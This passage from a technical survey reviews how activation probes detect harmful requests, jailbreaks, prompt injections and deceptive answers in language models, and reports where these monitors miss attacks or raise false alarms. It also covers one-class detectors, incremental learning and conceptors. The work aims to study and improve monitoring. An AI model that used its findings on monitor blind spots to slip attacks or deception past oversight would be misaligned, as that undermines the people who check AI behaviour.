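Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained SVM probes on seven language models to separate harmful requests from harmless ones. The harmless requests came from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions. The harmful ones came from either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions. On new examples from the same datasets, every probe was at least 98.8% accurate. On three datasets that were absent from training, the errors were very uneven:

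- The probes wrongly flagged 5–21% of Dolly, another set of ordinary instructions.
- They missed 70–100% of HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests.
- They missed 57–100% of AdvBench, another such collection.

Most of these errors were misses, in which a harmful request was classified as harmless. That fits the open-space argument, since an unseen kind of request can fall on the wrong side of the boundary whether it is harmful or harmless. The wording of the requests may also have caused more misses. If the harmful training examples were mostly questions and the harmless ones mostly commands, a probe could do well in training by telling questions from commands, and would then classify a harmful command as harmless.

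Wang and colleagues tested for false positives by having GPT-4o replace the harmful part of each request while keeping its structure, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. Probes trained on the original requests flagged 63–92% of these harmless versions. When GPT-4o also changed the phrasing, the rate fell to 0–17%. The probes also flagged 40–80% of safe questions containing alarming words, such as how to "kill" a Python process. When asked, the language models classified at least 96% of requests correctly, so the probes' errors don't come from the models being unable to distinguish harmful requests from safe ones.

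Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, tested probes on held-out data more systematically, using 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets. The harmful prompts included jailbreaks, which are meant to make a model ignore its safety rules, and prompt injections, which hide instructions in material such as emails. Fomin trained a logistic regression probe on all the datasets but one, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for each dataset. On Llama-3.1-8B, the AUROC fell from 0.996 with ordinary cross-validation to 0.912 on held-out datasets. On three other models, the drop was between 0.08 and 0.17.

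*Latent Undertow* (David, Fomin and LeVi, 2026) extended the test to 29 datasets and five probe designs. The linear probe's AUROC fell from 0.998 to an average of 0.814 on the seven held-out datasets that contained both harmful and harmless prompts. The best design, an attention probe that learns which tokens to weight most, averaged 0.918.

These averages hide very large differences between datasets. The table gives error rates at a fixed threshold of 0.5 for some of the datasets that contain only one kind of prompt. All the probes read the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B.

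| Held-out dataset | Error | Fomin, logistic regression | David and colleagues, linear | David and colleagues, attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolly (instructions) | false positives | 0.4% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| OpenOrca (instructions) | false positives | 2% | 39% | 4% |
| Enron (office emails) | false positives | 17% | 26% | 35% |
| xLAM (use of software tools) | false positives | not tested | 93% | 0.5% |
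| APIGen-MT (longer tool-use conversations) | false positives | not tested | 99.6% | 97% |
| AdvBench (harmful requests) | misses | 9% | 4% | 2% |
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | misses | 57% | 57% | 36% |
| InjecAgent (injections in tool output) | misses | 1% | 0% | 44% |
| LLMail (injections in emails) | misses | 29% | 21% | 77% |

APIGen-MT is the clearest example of an unseen class falling well inside the region a detector accepts as positive. All five probe designs flagged at least 97% of its harmless conversations. One plausible reason is that multi-step tool use appeared mainly in attacks in the remaining training data, so the probes learned to treat the format itself as a sign of malicious text. The attention probe classified xLAM almost perfectly but failed on APIGen-MT, so good performance on one new kind of harmless text is weak evidence of good performance on another.

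Setting a new threshold for each dataset doesn't fix the probes either. With thresholds set for a 1% false positive rate, David and colleagues' linear probe caught 97% of malicious prompts in ordinary cross-validation, but averaged only 39% on the seven mixed datasets when they were held out.

Fomin traces the problem partly to how benchmarks are built. Eleven of the 17 datasets in the held-out test (after merging two similar ones) were entirely malicious or entirely benign, so a probe could predict the labels of their prompts by identifying the dataset. A linear classifier could identify a prompt's dataset from its activation 89% of the time.

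A stricter test left whole categories of data out of training. Leaving out all five benign datasets at once raised the false positive rate from about 6% to 10%. Leaving out both collections of harmful requests raised the miss rate from 29% to 55%. In these experiments, unfamiliar attacks were usually a bigger problem than unfamiliar harmless text. Tool use was the major exception.

### False alarms from deception probes

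Deception probes give false alarms for a related reason. The contrast they are trained on may not be the one that matters in use. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) studies a common design that uses instruction pairs. The model receives each factual statement twice, once after an instruction to act as an honest person and once after an instruction to act as a deceptive person. Logistic regression then learns to separate the two sets of activations. The researchers ignore the last five tokens of each statement so that the probe can't just learn whether the statement is true.

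On Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, the standard probe flagged many harmless pieces of fiction as deceptive. It also flagged an honest answer in a role that called for dishonesty, a Boeing spokesperson with orders to protect the company's reputation. When an airline executive asked whether Boeing had known about software problems before the 737 MAX crashes, the model told the truth. The authors suggest that the probe may respond to a departure from what the role demands. A probe trained with instructions about overt lies classified the answer correctly.

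Such false positives were common on MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to lie. On its questions about known facts, the standard probe's AUROC was 0.374, meaning it tended to score honest answers higher than lies.

Natarajan and colleagues wrote 57 alternative instruction pairs, some for particular kinds of deception such as concealment or bluffing. Over ten test datasets, the results were:

| Choice of instruction pair | Mean AUROC | MASK known facts |
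|---|---|---|
| Standard pair | 0.689 | 0.374 |
| One pair chosen on validation data | 0.721 | not stated |
| Best deception-specific pair for each dataset, chosen afterwards | 0.797 | 0.697 |

The last row overstates the gain because the best probe was chosen using the test results, though some of the gain seems real. When the researchers chose the best probe on half of a dataset, it was also the best of 16 on the other half 45% of the time, compared with 6% by chance. In tests made for specific kinds of deception, the matching probe beat the standard one in 12 of 16 cases. These results are all AUROC figures, so they don't show how many false alarms a better pair would prevent at a usable threshold.

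Probes trained directly on examples from the test datasets reached an AUROC of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. A linear probe could therefore separate the classes in those nine, but training on the instruction pairs had produced a different direction. However, the near-perfect probes were tested on data from the same datasets they were trained on, and they might also fail on a new dataset.

### Broader and harder negatives

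The most obvious fix is to train on more kinds of negatives. In the worked example, including llamas adds a second condition, y < 2, to x > 0. Together, the two conditions accept 98% of dogs and 2% of llamas, but also 99.9% of an unseen class at (3, −4), on the other side of the dogs from the llamas. Each new flat boundary closes off one direction, and enclosing a bounded region in d dimensions takes at least d + 1 of them, or 4,097 for the activations of Llama-3.1-8B. Real inputs don't fill every direction, so far fewer may be enough, but nobody can tell in advance which ones are needed.

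The two held-out-dataset studies give a rough idea of how much the variety of negatives alone helps. Fomin had five purely benign datasets, and David and colleagues had 13, including the same five. When those five were held out, the linear probe trained on the larger collection had about the same false positive rate as Fomin's on three, a higher rate on Enron and a far higher rate on OpenOrca. The studies also differed in their malicious data and fitting procedures, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of broader negatives. It does show that adding datasets doesn't guarantee fewer false positives on new ones. Similarly, in anomaly detection, training on a few known kinds of labelled anomalies can bias a detector against the others.

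Synthetic negatives are easier to obtain than real ones. Hein and colleagues trained image classifiers to be equally unsure of every class on noise images, half of them made by shuffling the pixels of real photographs. Training on the noise images themselves still left the classifiers confident on similar images, so they searched around each noise image for the point where the network was most confident and trained on that point instead. This reduced confidence on noise and on unrelated photographs, with similar accuracy on the original task. Noise of this kind mainly guards against inputs unlike the training data, so it is less likely to stop a dog detector from responding to wolves.

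Training on hard negatives addresses false positives on classes that resemble the concept. For the harmful-request probes, the natural candidates are safe questions with alarming words and harmless rewrites that keep the structure of a harmful request. Wang and colleagues used both only for testing, so how much training on them would help is still unknown.

Methods that try to make a probe ignore the source of its data have had little effect so far. Fomin tried seven, including reweighting the datasets and removing the 16 directions that best identified them. Held-out accuracy changed by between −1.75 and +0.7 percentage points. Removing the directions raised accuracy on LLMail by 21 points and lowered it on InjecAgent by 34, probably because some of those directions also help identify attacks.

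David and colleagues had more success by adding a fixed, neutral text of about 30 tokens after each prompt and probing the activation at the end of that text, where the immediate context is the same for every input. The linear probe's held-out accuracy rose from 77.5% to 81.5%.

### Rejecting unfamiliar inputs

The other approach is to limit how far from the training data a detector may report a concept. Scheirer and colleagues added a second plane parallel to the first, on the far side of the positives, so the detector reports the concept only for points between the two planes. They trained detectors on one class of photographs and a few negative classes from one collection, then tested them against up to 211 negative classes from another. In all but one comparison with ordinary linear SVMs, their method had a significantly better F-measure, which combines the share of positives found with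 the share of reports that are correct.

However, a slab limits only the score. In the worked example, accepting only points with 0 < x < 6 would exclude an unseen class at (12, 0) but still accept 99.7% of llamas. The experiments also used hand-designed image features, so the size of the benefit may differ for network activations.

A one-class gate limits how far an activation can be, in any direction, from some part of the training data. The detector reports the concept only if the activation passes the gate and the probe's score is high enough. In two dimensions, the gate makes the probe unnecessary, because the circle around the dogs lies entirely within x > 0. In 1,000 dimensions, the gate adds little to the probe. The combination accepts about 0.1% of teapots, because the probe rejects the rest, but it still accepts 90% of llamas. The gate also rejects 5% of dogs in both cases, so it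 is worth adding only if its distance measure can detect the new classes.

Fomin also tested a classifier that measures the Mahalanobis distance to the average malicious prompt and the average benign prompt, and favours the closer one. Although it uses distances, it only picks the better-fitting class, as LDA does, so it can't reject unfamiliar inputs. It had fewer false positives than logistic regression on all five benign datasets, with 7% on Enron compared with 17%. But it missed 66% of LLMail compared with 29%, and its overall accuracy was lower, at 76.0% compared with 81.8%. Some of the difference may reflect a stricter effective threshold.

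The best measure for a gate depends on the network. In image tests, *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* found that scores based on the margin between classes worked best in convolutional networks when the new images were similar to the training data, while scores based on the geometry of the activations became more competitive as the images grew less similar. In fine-tuned vision transformers, the best scores mostly measured how badly a low-dimensional model of the training data reconstructs an activation. The paper also showed that how tightly a new network's training activations cluster could predict a shortlist of good scores for it, without any unfamiliar images.

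How to handle an input that the gate rejects depends on how much harm a missed detection would do. A dog detector can safely treat the input as "no dog". In a monitor for harmful requests, the same rule would remove the false alarms on tool use but also let through any attack unlike those in training. Such a monitor is safer if it sends unfamiliar inputs to a slower check, or treats unfamiliarity itself as a warning, as guardrails trained only on safe text do.

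## Adding and combining detectors one concept at a time

A set of detectors is modular if adding, removing or replacing one leaves the score and threshold of every other detector unchanged. For example, adding a wolf detector to a modular set that already covers dogs, cats and teapots requires fitting only the wolf detector. Modularity matters most when the list of concepts is long, keeps growing, or belongs to several people who don't share their data.

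The usual argument is that one-class detectors are modular and jointly trained classifiers are not. A one-class detector for "dog" depends only on examples of dogs, so adding wolves can't affect it. A jointly trained classifier usually ends in a softmax, which turns the scores for all K classes into probabilities that add up to 1:

pₖ(a) = exp(wₖ·a + bₖ) / Σⱼ exp(wⱼ·a + bⱼ)

Suppose a picture scores 3 for "dog" and 1 for "cat". The probability of "dog" is 88%. If we add a class "wolf" for which the picture also scores 3, the probability of "dog" falls to 47%, although neither the picture nor the dog weights have changed.

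Training also ties the classes together. Every wolf picture in the training data pushes the weights of all the other classes away from it. If the new data contain only wolves, no pictures of other classes counteract this, and the classifier soon labels everything "wolf", a failure researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

### Modular detectors that use negatives

The argument holds for softmax classifiers, but modularity doesn't require one-class training. Suppose we train a separate logistic regression probe for each of 100 concepts, always against the same 1,000 background texts. Adding a 101st concept means fitting one more probe against those texts and leaves the other 100 unchanged, so these contrastive detectors are fully modular. AxBench, a benchmark for concept methods in language models, also shares negatives between concepts.

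Detectors are not modular when their training data depend on the list of concepts. In one-versus-rest training, the negatives for each concept are the positives for all the others, so adding a 101st concept changes the negatives for all 100 existing detectors. One-class detectors have the same problem if they share a covariance matrix that is updated with each new concept, because each update changes every Mahalanobis distance. Gangloff's concept directions are not modular either, because they subtract the average over the texts for all the concepts. With K equally sized concepts, adding another of the same size moves that average 1/(K + 1) of the way towards the new concept's mean, which changes every direction.

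A probe trained only on a fixed set of negatives, though, can't use helpful examples collected later. Pictures of wolves collected to add a "wolf" detector, for example, are also hard negatives for "dog". A sensible compromise is to refit the few detectors closest to the new concept and leave the rest unchanged.

Sometimes refitting everything is so cheap that modularity hardly matters. Momeni, Xiao and Liu (2025), in *AnaCP*, describe how to update a ridge regression classifier for all classes without keeping any old examples. It needs two running totals:

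G ← G + XᵀX and H ← H + XᵀY

Here each row of X is a new activation, and each row of Y has a 1 in the column of the right class and 0 elsewhere. The weights are W = (G + λI)⁻¹H. Training on all the data at once would give exactly the same weights. For 768-dimensional activations, G has about 590,000 entries, however many classes there are.

This classifier is contrastive, since each class serves as a negative for the others, and adding a class changes all the weights. But the column of H for class c is just the sum of its activations, n_c μ_c, so its weights are

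w_c = n_c (G + λI)⁻¹ μ_c

Each class has its own mean, and G contains everything the classes share. Freezing G would make the classifier modular and closely resembling LDA with a stored background. Removing a class is harder than adding one because its examples remain in G as negatives unless someone has stored their contribution separately.

### Classes that arrive in sequence

Class-incremental learning provides the most direct evidence of how much modularity reduces accuracy. The learner receives a few classes at a time, usually can't return to earlier data, and at the end must choose among all the classes. Every test picture belongs to one of these classes, so the results show how well comparing the outputs of separate models identifies the right class, but not how the models handle inputs from unseen classes.

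van de Ven, Li and Tolias (2021), in *Class-Incremental Learning with Generative Classifiers*, trained one model per class. Their reasoning was that an ordinary classifier learns p(class | input), which is heavily biased towards whichever classes it has seen most recently. The distribution p(input | class) has no such bias, because it describes one class at a time. They used variational autoencoders (VAEs), networks that compress an input into a short code and reconstruct it, and estimated how probable each input was under each class's VAE. The prediction was the class with the highest probability.

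| Method | MNIST (digits) | CIFAR-10 (photographs) | CIFAR-100 (photographs) | CORe50 (filmed objects) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training in sequence | 19.9% | 18.7% | 8.0% | 18.7% |
| Class means with shared covariance | 87.3% | 38.4% | 44.5% | 70.8% |
| One VAE per class | 93.8% | 56.0% | 49.6% | 70.8% |
| Ordinary training on all classes together | 98.2% | 82.1% | 54.1% | 71.9% |

MNIST's ten digits were presented two at a time, so a classifier that always chooses one of the last two digits scores 19.9%. The separate VAEs avoided this failure. On CIFAR-10, where they learned from raw pixels, they were still 26 percentage points behind joint training. On the last two datasets, all the methods used features from a pretrained network, and the gap was five points or less.

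van de Ven and colleagues also trained an ordinary classifier on pictures generated by the same VAEs. On CIFAR-10 it reached only 13.7%, compared with 56.0% when they used the VAEs directly. The generated pictures were poor, so a one-class model can be good enough to compare classes and still be a bad source of training data.

### Prediction error as a one-class score

A full model of the pictures may be more than the task requires. Zając, Tuytelaars and van de Ven (2023), in *Prediction Error-Based Classification for Class-Incremental Learning*, replaced it with something much simpler:

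1. Create a "teacher" network h with random weights and freeze it.
2. For each class c, create a smaller "student" network g_c.
3. Train each student on its own class only, to reproduce the teacher's output, by minimising ‖g_c(x) − h(x)‖².
4. Run a new input x through the teacher and all the students, and choose the class whose student has the smallest error.

The teacher's outputs have no meaning in themselves, but a student trained on dogs has learned to match them only on inputs like dogs, so its error is usually larger on other inputs. The negative of this error is a one-class score. The method adapts a technique for finding novel situations in reinforcement learning.

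Zając and colleagues allowed each method a single pass through the data and matched the number of parameters for most methods. When the CIFAR-10 classes arrived one at a time, the prediction-error method reached 58.9% accuracy, compared with 42.7% for one VAE per class, 41.4% for class means with a shared covariance, and 40.6% for experience replay, which stores 500 old examples and retrains on them. When classes arrived in pairs, replay rose to 57.5% because the classifier could contrast two classes at once. The prediction-error method stayed at 58.9% because it never compares classes during training.

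Modularity still had drawbacks. Training on all the classes together reached 74.2% accuracy in one pass and 93.3% in fifty. On pictures of house numbers, the best replay method scored 80.7%, compared with 68.7% for prediction error. Zając and colleagues also acknowledge that separate student networks can't share what they learn. Each new class adds another network.

### One mean per class on frozen features

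When a pretrained network already provides good features, much simpler models come close to the accuracy of joint training. Kaymak and colleagues tested their frozen shared covariance by building a system from half the classes of CIFAR-100 and then adding the other half, with at most 50 examples per class. Final accuracy was 85.3%, compared with 85.7% for LDA with access to all the data and 89.7% for fine-tuning the network on everything. Giving each new class its own covariance made the classes more independent but lowered accuracy to 82.9%, probably because 50 examples are far too few to estimate a covariance.

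The features matter more than this choice. With a weaker pretrained network, the same method reached 62.6%, and fine-tuning 72.4%.

Momeni and colleagues compared several methods on features from DINO-v2, a vision network pretrained without labels:

| Method | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-R | CUB (birds) | Cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest class mean | 86.2% | 75.1% | 86.9% | 55.4% |
| Class means with shared covariance | 87.6% | 77.3% | 89.5% | 87.2% |
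| AnaCP | 92.2% | 86.6% | 90.6% | 90.7% |
| Linear probe trained on all classes together | 89.3% | 82.5% | 89.3% | 86.8% |
| Network fine-tuned on all classes together | 93.4% | 88.8% | 89.9% | 89.9% |

Class means with a shared covariance slightly beat the jointly trained probe on birds and cars, and were 1.7 and 5.2 points behind on the other two. So for linear detectors on good frozen features, adding classes one at a time works nearly as well as training them jointly. The shared covariance is essential for cars, where it adds 32 points.

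AnaCP, the method of Momeni and colleagues, uses contrast between classes without storing old images. It moves the class means apart, then learns a projection that pulls each class towards its new position. Both steps use only running totals like those for ridge regression. AnaCP came within about two points of full fine-tuning on all four datasets and exceeded it on two, so contrast between classes still helped.

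### Why detection decides the outcome

Kim, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *A Theoretical Study on Solving Continual Learning*, explain what separately trained models need in order to work together. (This is a different group from the one that introduced concept activation vectors.) They call each batch of classes a task and split the probability of a class into two factors:

P(class j of task k | x) = P(class j | x, task k) × P(task k | x)

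The first factor is within-task prediction and the second is task identification. Suppose task 1 contains dogs and cats and task 2 contains teapots and kettles. If the task 1 model gives "dog" a probability of 0.9 and the system gives task 1 a probability of 0.7, the overall probability of "dog" is 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. With the usual logarithmic loss, the losses of the two factors add, since −ln 0.63 = −ln 0.9 − ln 0.7.

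Task identification is harder than within-task prediction because each model is trained on its own task's classes together, but not on those of other tasks. Kim and colleagues prove that task identification is equivalent, up to a constant factor, to out-of-distribution detection, which here means deciding for each task separately whether an input belongs to it.

If the system gives the correct task a probability of at least 1 − ε, every other task has a probability of at most ε, so the same probabilities also work as yes-or-no detectors, each wrong by at most ε. For the other direction of the proof, we can divide each detector's probability by the sum of all the detectors' probabilities. If the correct detector outputs 0.99 and nine others output 0.01 each, the correct task gets a probability of 0.92. With 99 others, it gets only 0.5, so detectors that are good enough for ten tasks may be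 inadequate for a hundred.

If every task contains a single class, within-task prediction is trivial and the result depends entirely on the detectors. This is the case when a set of one-class concept detectors is used to decide which concept an input shows. But the theorem only requires the detectors to reject the other known classes, which is easier than rejecting everything unfamiliar.

Kim and colleagues tested the theory by combining HAT with two methods of detecting inputs that don't belong to a task. HAT largely prevents forgetting by reserving parts of a network for each task. On CIFAR-100 split into ten tasks, the better detector raised the average AUROC from 0.778 to 0.845 and the final accuracy from 41.2% to 63.3%.

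Within-task accuracy also rose, from 84% to 92%, so better detection doesn't explain the whole gain. Dividing final accuracy by within-task accuracy gives a rough estimate of how often the system identified the right task, which rose from 49% to 69%. The within-task improvement alone would have raised final accuracy only to about 45%.

CSI, the better detector, treats rotated copies of the training pictures as negatives, so it is not purely one-class. It still needs no data from other classes and stays modular, but part of its performance comes from these artificial negatives.

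### Comparing each class with the rest

Saved examples of other tasks can improve task identification further. Lin and colleagues estimate how much more probable an input is under one task than under all the others. This is the same likelihood ratio that justified using background data. Their method, TPL, adds two numbers for each task: a score that rises as the input gets closer to the task's own classes in Mahalanobis distance, and the input's distance to the nearest saved examples from other tasks.

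Suppose one picture is 2 units from the average dog and 0.5 from the nearest saved wolf, and another is 2.5 units from the average dog and 6 from the nearest saved example of another class. The first picture gets the better one-class score for "dog", but the second is the better match by the ratio of the two distances.

HAT with a pretrained network averaged 63.4% accuracy over five benchmarks. Adding the ratio raised this to 71.3%, and combining the ratio with the classifier's highest score gave 76.2%. Training on all classes together reached 81.3%. Replacing the estimate for other tasks with a uniform distribution gave worse results, so the saved examples contribute.

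It is not obvious why a ratio should help here, because choosing the most probable task already compares each task with the others. If every model gave a correct density pₜ in the same space, the ratio for task t out of T would be

(T − 1) pₜ / (Σⱼ pⱼ − pₜ)

For a given input, the sum is the same for every task, so the task with the largest pₜ also has the largest ratio, and using the ratio could never change the decision. But in TPL the densities are crude approximations, and each task has its own features, so raw scores from different tasks aren't on the same scale. The ratio first compares two quantities within one feature space, which probably accounts for much of the gain.

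This makes the method somewhat less modular, because each task's score now depends on which other tasks exist, although adding a task only requires adding its examples to the store. The store can be fairly small. Halving it, to 100 pictures for CIFAR-10 and 1,000 for the larger datasets, lowered average accuracy from 76.2% to 75.6%.

### Scores on different scales

The problem of units affects simple detectors too. Suppose that along one coordinate dogs have mean 0 and standard deviation 3, while wolves have mean 6 and standard deviation 1. An input at 4.2 is 1.4 standard deviations from the average dog and 1.8 from the average wolf, so it is closer to dogs by Mahalanobis distance. But the density of wolves there is about 1.6 times that of dogs, because wolves are less spread out, and comparing distances leaves out this difference.

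Training can also change the scale of a detector's scores. When Zając and colleagues doubled the number of examples for one CIFAR-10 class and halved it for another, the accuracy of their prediction-error method fell from 58.9% to 29.0%. A student with more training steps presumably matches the teacher's outputs better even on examples from other classes, so its class is predicted too often. Giving every class the same number of training steps restored accuracy to 55.8%. Rescaling each class's score using 500 saved examples restored it to 57.3%.

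Calibration adds less where the models are already comparable. Kim and colleagues replaced each task's output f with αf + β, choosing α and β using a few saved examples. This raised the accuracy of their main CIFAR-100 system from 63.3% to 65.2%. Lin and colleagues found that calibrating the probabilities from different tasks had little effect on their method.

Fitting all the scales together loses modularity again, because adding a class changes the comparison. Converting each detector's score to a percentile on a fixed background set can preserve it. If a dog detector and a teapot detector both use the 99.9th percentile as their threshold, each flags 0.1% of the background. They then flag background examples equally often, but equal percentiles don't show which concept is more probable, because that also depends on how common each concept is and how often its true examples reach that percentile.

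Many uses of concept detectors don't need this comparison. A picture can show both a dog and a teapot, so each detector can test for its own concept with its own threshold.

### False alarms add up

Answering separate questions has its own cost, because false alarms add up across detectors just as they do across repeated checks. If 100 independent detectors each have a 1% false positive rate, the chance that at least one of them raises a false alarm on an input with none of the concepts is

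1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 63%

Real detectors are not independent. If 100 detectors each have a 1% false-alarm rate, the chance that at least one raises a false alarm on a given input can be anywhere from 1%, if they all make the same mistakes, to 100%, if their false alarms never coincide. The average number of false alarms per input is 100 × 1% = 1 however much their mistakes overlap.

To keep the overall chance of a false alarm at 1%, each of the 100 detectors would need a false positive rate of about 0.01%, assuming they are independent. By Gao's formula, certifying that rate with 95% confidence requires about 30,000 negatives with no false alarms. The detectors can share these negatives if none contains any of the concepts, but certifying all 100 detectors at once with the same confidence would require more.

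Adding a detector can make a system worse even if the existing detectors' scores stay the same. If the system has a fixed limit on total false alarms, each added detector forces the existing ones to use stricter thresholds, so they miss more real cases.

A softmax classifier avoids multiple alarms because it assigns every input to exactly one class. It therefore needs a "none of these" class or a rule for rejecting inputs that fit no class, such as a cat shown to the fruit-or-vegetable classifier.

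### When the network changes

All these detectors assume that the network stays frozen. When its owner trains it further, the same dog picture produces a different activation, and the stored mean no longer marks where dogs are. Xu and Krawczyk (2026), in *Revisiting Prototype Rehearsal for Exemplar-Free Continual Learning*, measure this prototype drift as the distance between the class mean under the old network and under the new one:

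δ = ‖μ_new − μ_old‖

Computing μ_new exactly requires running the original dog pictures through the new network, which is impossible if nobody kept them. In class-incremental learning, drift biases predictions towards the newest classes, whose means are still accurate.

Contrastive detectors also become outdated. In the earlier two-dimensional example, dogs had mean (3, 0), the one-class detector accepted points within 2.45 units of it, and the linear detector accepted x > 0. If an update moves the dogs' mean 4.2 units to (0, 3), the one-class detector misses more than 96% of dogs and the linear one misses half. The one-class detector does worse because it restricts both coordinates, while the linear one restricts only x. If the update instead moved the mean to (−3, 0), both would miss nearly all dogs.

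One remedy estimates how far the old means have moved and corrects them. Another, prototype rehearsal, generates artificial activations around the stored means and includes them when training on new classes. Xu and Krawczyk argue that the usual version, which samples from a Gaussian around each mean, produces too few examples near the boundaries with other classes. They instead place artificial examples between an old mean p and a nearby activation e from a new class:

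x̃ = λp + (1 − λ)e, with λ above ½

These examples are closer to the old class but lie towards the disputed region, so they act somewhat like hard examples. Xu and Krawczyk report that their full method, which also reweights the classes, closes and often reverses the gap between rehearsal and methods that correct the means.

The simplest way to protect a concept detector is to store its training examples and refit it after every update. A one-class detector needs only its positives for this, while a contrastive detector also needs its negatives or a background set.

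### Conceptors

A more elaborate way to combine concepts is to represent each by a matrix and combine the matrices with AND, OR and NOT. Postmus and Abreu (2024), in *Steering Large Language Models using Conceptors*, applied such matrices, called conceptors, to language models. Fitting one takes only positives. With the activations of n positives as the rows of X, compute

R = XᵀX / n and C = R(R + α⁻²I)⁻¹

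R is the correlation matrix of the positives, computed without subtracting their mean. C is the matrix that best reconstructs the positives while a penalty keeps its entries small. The aperture α sets the strength of the penalty.

C is a soft version of the subspace detector. Along a direction where R has eigenvalue r, it multiplies the activation by a gain of r / (r + α⁻²), which lies between 0 and 1. With α = 1, a direction with r = 9 gets a gain of 0.9 and one with r = 1 gets 0.5. A larger aperture α moves all the nonzero gains closer to 1.

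The Boolean operations are:

- NOT C = I − C
- C₁ AND C₂ = (C₁⁻¹ + C₂⁻¹ − I)⁻¹
- C₁ OR C₂ = NOT (NOT C₁ AND NOT C₂)

OR gives the same result as adding the two correlation matrices and computing a conceptor from the sum. None of the operations needs the original examples.

Suppose dogs and wolves both vary strongly along one direction, such as "furry animal", and only dogs vary strongly along a second. The gains might be:

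| Conceptor | Shared direction | Dog direction |
|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| wolf | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| NOT wolf | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| dog AND wolf | 0.73 | 0.10 |
| dog OR wolf | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| dog AND NOT wolf | 0.20 | 0.82 |

The logic is only approximate. In ordinary logic "dog AND dog" is "dog", but combining a gain of 0.5 with itself gives 0.33 under AND and 0.67 under OR. Only gains of 0 or 1 stay the same.

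A conceptor C can act as a detector by scoring an activation a of length 1 with aᵀCa. This score is the positive evidence, and it is high when a lies along directions in which the concept's positive examples have large components. The negative evidence is computed the same way, using the conceptor obtained by combining the conceptors of all the other concepts with OR and then applying NOT. Jaeger, who introduced conceptors in 2014, added the two scores together for classification.

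The table shows why both are useful. Suppose a wolf's activation lies entirely along the shared direction and a dog's is split equally between the two directions. The "dog" conceptor gives both animals a score of 0.9, so positive evidence can't separate them. "NOT wolf" gives the wolf 0.2 and the dog 0.55. Adding the scores gives 1.1 for the wolf and 1.45 for the dog, so the dog ranks higher.

Positive evidence is one-class and modular, while negative evidence depends on every other concept in the collection. Adding a concept still only requires updating the stored matrices, but these are large. Postmus and Abreu give 67 megabytes for one conceptor at 4,096 dimensions, so 100 concepts would take 6.7 gigabytes. A mean vector takes about 16 kilobytes.

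### Steering is not detection

Recent work on conceptors in language models is mostly about steering. Postmus and Abreu multiplied GPT-J's activations by a conceptor to make it perform simple tasks. When the task was naming a country's capital, this method reached 82% accuracy, compared with 32% for adding the average activation and 64% for adding a mean-centred one. Combining two conceptors with AND also worked better than averaging two directions when the model had to do two tasks at once, such as translating a word into French and giving its antonym.

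A conceptor that steers a model well can still be a poor detector because its strongest directions, like the top principal components, need not represent the concept. If they reflect grammar or text length, keeping them during steering helps the model keep writing fluently, but including them in a detector raises the scores of texts that lack the concept.

In *Conceptors for Semantic Steering*, Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues (2026) asked whether conceptors should include opposing examples. For sentiment in two Gemma models, they measured how much of the difference-in-means direction lay within the ten strongest directions of the fitted data. Those ten directions captured at least 95% of it when the data included both positive and negative sentences, but about 10% when it included either kind alone.

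*The Geometry Of Conceptors In Neural-Activation Spaces* (Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by the same group, suggests that much of the advantage of using both poles can come from the choice of centre. The researchers tested three concepts in five language models, using 20 directions and measuring how well they preserved the contrast in a group of texts left out of the fitting. Using both poles beat using the positive pole alone in all 15 cases when they subtracted each fit's own mean, but in only four when they subtracted the same centre in every fit. On sentiment in the smaller Gemma model, for example, using both poles scored 75.5% against 52.3% for the positive pole alone with separate means, and 75.4% against 78.1% with a shared centre.

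Subtracting the positive examples' own mean removes the offset between them and everything else, and that offset often identifies the concept. In these tests, the opposing examples therefore helped largely by providing a reference point. Mean-centring with a background set also provides one.

The two sources also show that AND is useful only when the concepts' subspaces overlap enough. In the first, sentiment and political leaning had an overlap of only 0.19, on a scale from 0 for perpendicular subspaces to 1 for identical ones, which was too little for AND to be meaningful. AND worked better for attitudes to abortion and to LGBTQ rights, which overlapped by about 0.50. NOT requires a small overlap, because removing one concept then does less damage to the other.

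These papers come closest to detection when they test whether a conceptor's average gain, called its quota, can guide the choice of layer. Across layers, the quota's correlation with the AUROC of ordinary contrastive probes reached 0.96 in the first paper, though it was only 0.07–0.15 in two of the three models on a clinical depression dataset. A high quota may therefore help locate a good layer for a probe, but it doesn't show that the conceptor itself would detect the concept.

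A conceptor fitted to both poles would detect either one poorly, because its score (a − c)ᵀC(a − c), where c is the centre, is the same for two activations at opposite points around c. A "sentiment" conceptor can detect that a review expresses strong feelings, but distinguishing praise from complaint requires a signed direction such as difference-in-means.

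## What anomaly-detection experiments show about training on negatives

Anomaly-detection researchers have directly tested whether training on some kinds of negatives helps a detector reject others. Their standard benchmark, one-versus-rest, treats one class in a labelled set of pictures, such as dogs, as normal. The detector trains on pictures of dogs, with or without pictures of other things, and must then tell new pictures of dogs from pictures of classes it didn't train on. A dog detector faces the same problem, with normal pictures as its positives and missed anomalies as its false positives.

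In most of these experiments, researchers train the whole network, so negatives can change the features as well as the boundary. With a probe on a frozen network, negatives can change only the boundary, so the results may not fully carry over.

### Outlier exposure

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, started from the fact that unrelated pictures and text are available in enormous quantities. They trained detectors on such data as a stand-in for anomalies, and made sure it didn't overlap with the anomalies in the test. In their main experiments, a classifier with k classes minimises

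average of −ln f_y(x) over familiar inputs + λ × average of −(1/k) Σ_c ln f_c(x′) over outliers

Here f_c(x) is the probability the classifier gives to class c, and y is the correct class. The second term is smallest when every class gets the same probability, so it trains the classifier to spread its probability evenly across classes on outliers. The detector then flags any input whose highest class probability is low.

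The last two columns give the share of familiar inputs wrongly flagged when the threshold catches 95% of anomalies (90% for the two text datasets).

| Familiar data | AUROC before | AUROC after | Wrongly flagged before | Wrongly flagged after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
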